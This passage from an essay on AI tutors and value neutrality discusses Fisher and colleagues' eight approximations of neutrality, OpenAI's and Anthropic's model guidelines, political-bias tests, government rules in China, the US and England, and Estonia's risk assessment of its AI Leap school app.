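Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can build a politically neutral AI, and much of their reasoning applies to values in general. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. A moderate answer is still a position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. A model also picks up leanings from its training text and from the people who rate its answers. Even a model that is balanced on average can give a one-sided answer, because its output is partly random.

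They also argue that nobody can fully check neutrality, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. This seems too pessimistic about tutors. Companies write down many of the instructions they give tutors, and a trial can estimate a tutor's effect within a margin of error. A school may not be able to prove that a tutor is perfectly neutral, but it can still learn that one is closer to neutral than another.

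Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in accepting that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these to the homework question about ageing parents.

| Approximation | What would happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the tutor declines to discuss it | no help with the homework |
| Avoidance | it gives related facts, such as how many people live in care homes | a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
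| Reasonable pluralism | it sets out the main views | long answers; someone decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | it takes a side and labels its answer as one-sided | the answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | it gives every student the same answer | it ignores their circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | it follows each student's own outlook | it may entrench that outlook |
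| System transparency | the developer publishes the tutor's known leanings | the leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | different tutors lean in different ways | students may be confused, or may only ever use one |

These methods protect against different kinds of drift. A tutor that gives everyone the same answer can still push them all toward the same values, while one that mirrors each student may anchor or amplify the values they already have. When a student is writing an essay, setting out the main views usually works best, because the student needs the arguments anyway. But if a 13-year-old asks whether to skip her friend's party, a question about what she promised would probably help her more than a survey of moral outlooks.

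### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions as long as they didn't promote an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason much like Clayton's. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For instance, a model should help a user plan a tobacco company without first making them justify it ethically.

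In the same post, OpenAI concedes that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions, and that intelligence alone can't settle ethical trade-offs. The company made some of those decisions when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026, as announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the guidance now rests on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also dropped much of the old guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the cuts included instructions to love humanity and be curious. It is unclear whether curiosity in a tutor is a matter of style or a value, because a tutor that shows delight in a strange fact may teach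 something that a merely accurate one doesn't.

The Model Spec makes objectivity a default that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but another company could still build a school tutor on the same model and give it a point of view.

OpenAI announced separate principles for teenagers in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). They cover ages 13 to 17, so they were not written for a student who starts using a tutor at 11.

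Anthropic relies more on character than on rules to guide Claude's behavior. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and judgement it hopes the model will have. On contested political questions, Claude should offer balanced information in neutral language and generally keep its opinions to itself. It should also protect users' ability to reason for themselves, partly because a model that talks to so many people could influence society more than any one person. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be neutral about everything. It asks Claude not to tell white lies, even though many people consider them kind. A student who learned from Claude to put honesty before sparing someone's feelings would have learned a contested priority that Anthropic chose deliberately.

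Both companies aim for political neutrality, hold firm views on honesty and leave users to make their own choices. Neither promises that its approach will have a particular effect on students. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a company's intentions are only a rough guide to what a student will read.

### Tests of political bias

Both companies have tested their models for political bias. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In each pair, one request was written from a left-wing perspective and the other from a right-wing one, such as two requests for essays defending rival parties' health policies. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

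OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI checked the responses for five faults, including giving one side more coverage and presenting political opinions as the model's own. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models. The company also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses showed any political bias, a figure that is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

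These tests are useful, but they reveal little about value priorities. Suppose a tutor helps two students equally well with essays for opposite parties, and tells both that a sharper conclusion would impress the examiner. The tutor would pass because it treats left and right alike. But if it mentions marks to everyone, it could still make both students more focused on achievement.

A similar test for values would be easy to build. Researchers could invent two students, one who tells the tutor she is skipping a party to revise and another who says she is skipping revision to go to the party. They could then compare how warmly the tutor responds, how many doubts it raises and how much practical help it gives. A large difference would show that the tutor favours one priority. A small difference would be better, but it could come from a tutor that praises whatever students have already decided,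 so researchers would also need to test for flattery.

### What governments require

Under interim rules in force since August 2023, public generative AI services in China must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values that include prosperity, harmony, patriotism and devotion to one's work. The list also includes freedom, equality and democracy, so the main difference from Western lists is who decides what the words mean. A technical standard issued in 2024 asked providers to test their models on a large bank of questions and required at least 90% of the sampled answers to be acceptable.

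The United States has taken the opposite approach, at least in name. President Trump's July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order therefore mostly concerns developers' aims, and it allows disclosure as an alternative to neutrality. It also lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. People who see equal treatment of minorities as a basic standard, in Hand's sense, would say the order takes a side. It covers federal purchases, so it doesn't bind most American schools, but a company that sells one model to everyone may adjust it for all its customers.

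England requires schools to be neutral on some questions and to promote particular values on others. The law forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present opposing views on political issues in a balanced way. State schools must also promote democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance between people of different faiths and beliefs. The Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI in schools, updated in January 2026, deal more with how a product treats pupils. They include sections on manipulation and on emotional and social development, and warn against flattery and tactics that keep pupils using a product.

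| Place | Neutral between | Not neutral about |
|---|---|---|
| China | no requirement of neutrality | core socialist values |
| United States (federal purchases) | partisan and ideological positions | truth-seeking; "dogmas" such as diversity policies |
| England (schools) | political parties and partisan views | democracy, rule of law, liberty, respect and tolerance |

None of these rules addresses what years of use do to students. A tutor could comply with English law in every conversation and still lead students to value success more and helping others less, because neither priority is a partisan view. The standard on manipulation comes closest to covering this, but students' values can change gradually without any manipulation.

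### Estonia's risk assessment

The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu considered the question directly when AI Leap commissioned it to study the risks of the programme and its app. From January to June 2026, a team led by Margit Sutrop and Katrin Laas-Mikko examined the app and related documents, interviewed key people and identified 12 risks. According to AI Leap, the seventh is "value drift".

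Value drift here means the risk that an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state, rather than a change in a student's own priorities. Either could happen without the other. Students might ignore the conflicting values an app conveys, and an app that matches the state's values perfectly might still make them more competitive.

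The Tartu assessment also differs from neutralism in judging the app by whether it agrees with the state, rather than by whether it favours one contested way of life. Estonia's constitution commits the state to preserving the Estonian language and culture, and in the 2021 census more than a quarter of residents gave Russian as their first language. An app that put Estonian culture first would be consistent with the constitution, but some Russian-speaking students might not find it neutral. Most countries would face a similar problem.

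According to the assessment, keeping control at home also carries a risk, because an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure could be worse and less secure than a foreign one. The team mainly concludes that educational goals should guide the technology, not the other way round. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reports that the programme is already working with the Institute of the Estonian Language to assess how well language models fit the country's language and culture. The assessment is a set of expert judgements about what could go wrong, and AI Leap stresses that the harms won't necessarily happen.

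### Alternatives to neutrality

The simplest alternative is disclosure. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries. A tutor's label could show how often the tutor mentions marks or which side it tends to raise first. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised to be open about important rules in products such as ChatGPT, including significant changes made to comply with local laws, and Mowshowitz found that the 2026 revision left these commitments unchanged. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models influence even users who know about the bias, and warnings about one-sided writing assistants didn't help either. Labels would be more useful to the officials who choose a tutor than to an 11-year-old who uses it. They would also need a date and a version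 number, since the next update could make them wrong.

Several tutors might balance one another, but only if they lean in different directions and each student uses more than one. If one tutor leans towards achievement by 0.10 and another by 0.06, splitting the time equally between them still leaves an average lean of 0.08. If students choose for themselves, ambitious students may pick the tutor that leans more towards achievement. A school could avoid this by using one tutor for history and another for English, though students would have to get used to both.

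Local control has gone furthest in Estonia. The education ministry, local university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu for the country's schools, and the programme has its own team to refine the app's instructions, as Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, argues that if Estonia doesn't steer, private companies will. Some adaptations are clearly sensible, such as giving students in distress the Estonian emergency number instead of the American one. Values are harder to adapt. Given what Song and colleagues found about questionnaires, a ministry should check the advice the app gives students as well as its answers to questions about values.

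Prompts to reflect are meant to influence how students decide without influencing what they decide. Under the revised Model Spec, a model may point out overlooked consequences to someone about to send an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually want as their decision. Favero and colleagues give the example of Maike, a chatbot that guides learners through critical questions instead of giving them answers. Prompting reflection seems the best default for personal decisions, as long as the student goes first. If the girl says what is at stake in missing the party before the tutor adds anything, the tutor has less influence over which values come to mind. But a tutor that turned every question into self-examination would soon become tiresome, and reflection is not neutral towards tradition.

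Monitoring is the only alternative here that checks the effect on students, but it can conflict with privacy. Visak told Thian that students use AI as a kind of diary, mixing schoolwork with personal matters. Estonian law now treats their chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's explicit consent. Favero and colleagues write that students who feel watched may avoid intellectual risks. Schools can largely avoid these problems by testing the tutor with questions from invented students and giving real students an anonymous values questionnaire once a year.

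Monitoring would also force schools to decide what counts as a problem. If students came to value self-direction more and tradition less, Brighouse might accept the change, but the parents in Tennessee would not. A ministry that decided only after seeing the results would be tempted to call a change harmless if it liked the direction. Limits agreed in advance, as in the five-year trial, would prevent this if families whose values differ from the majority's helped set them. The ministry could then require the company to change the tutor if students' values moved beyond the limits in either direction.
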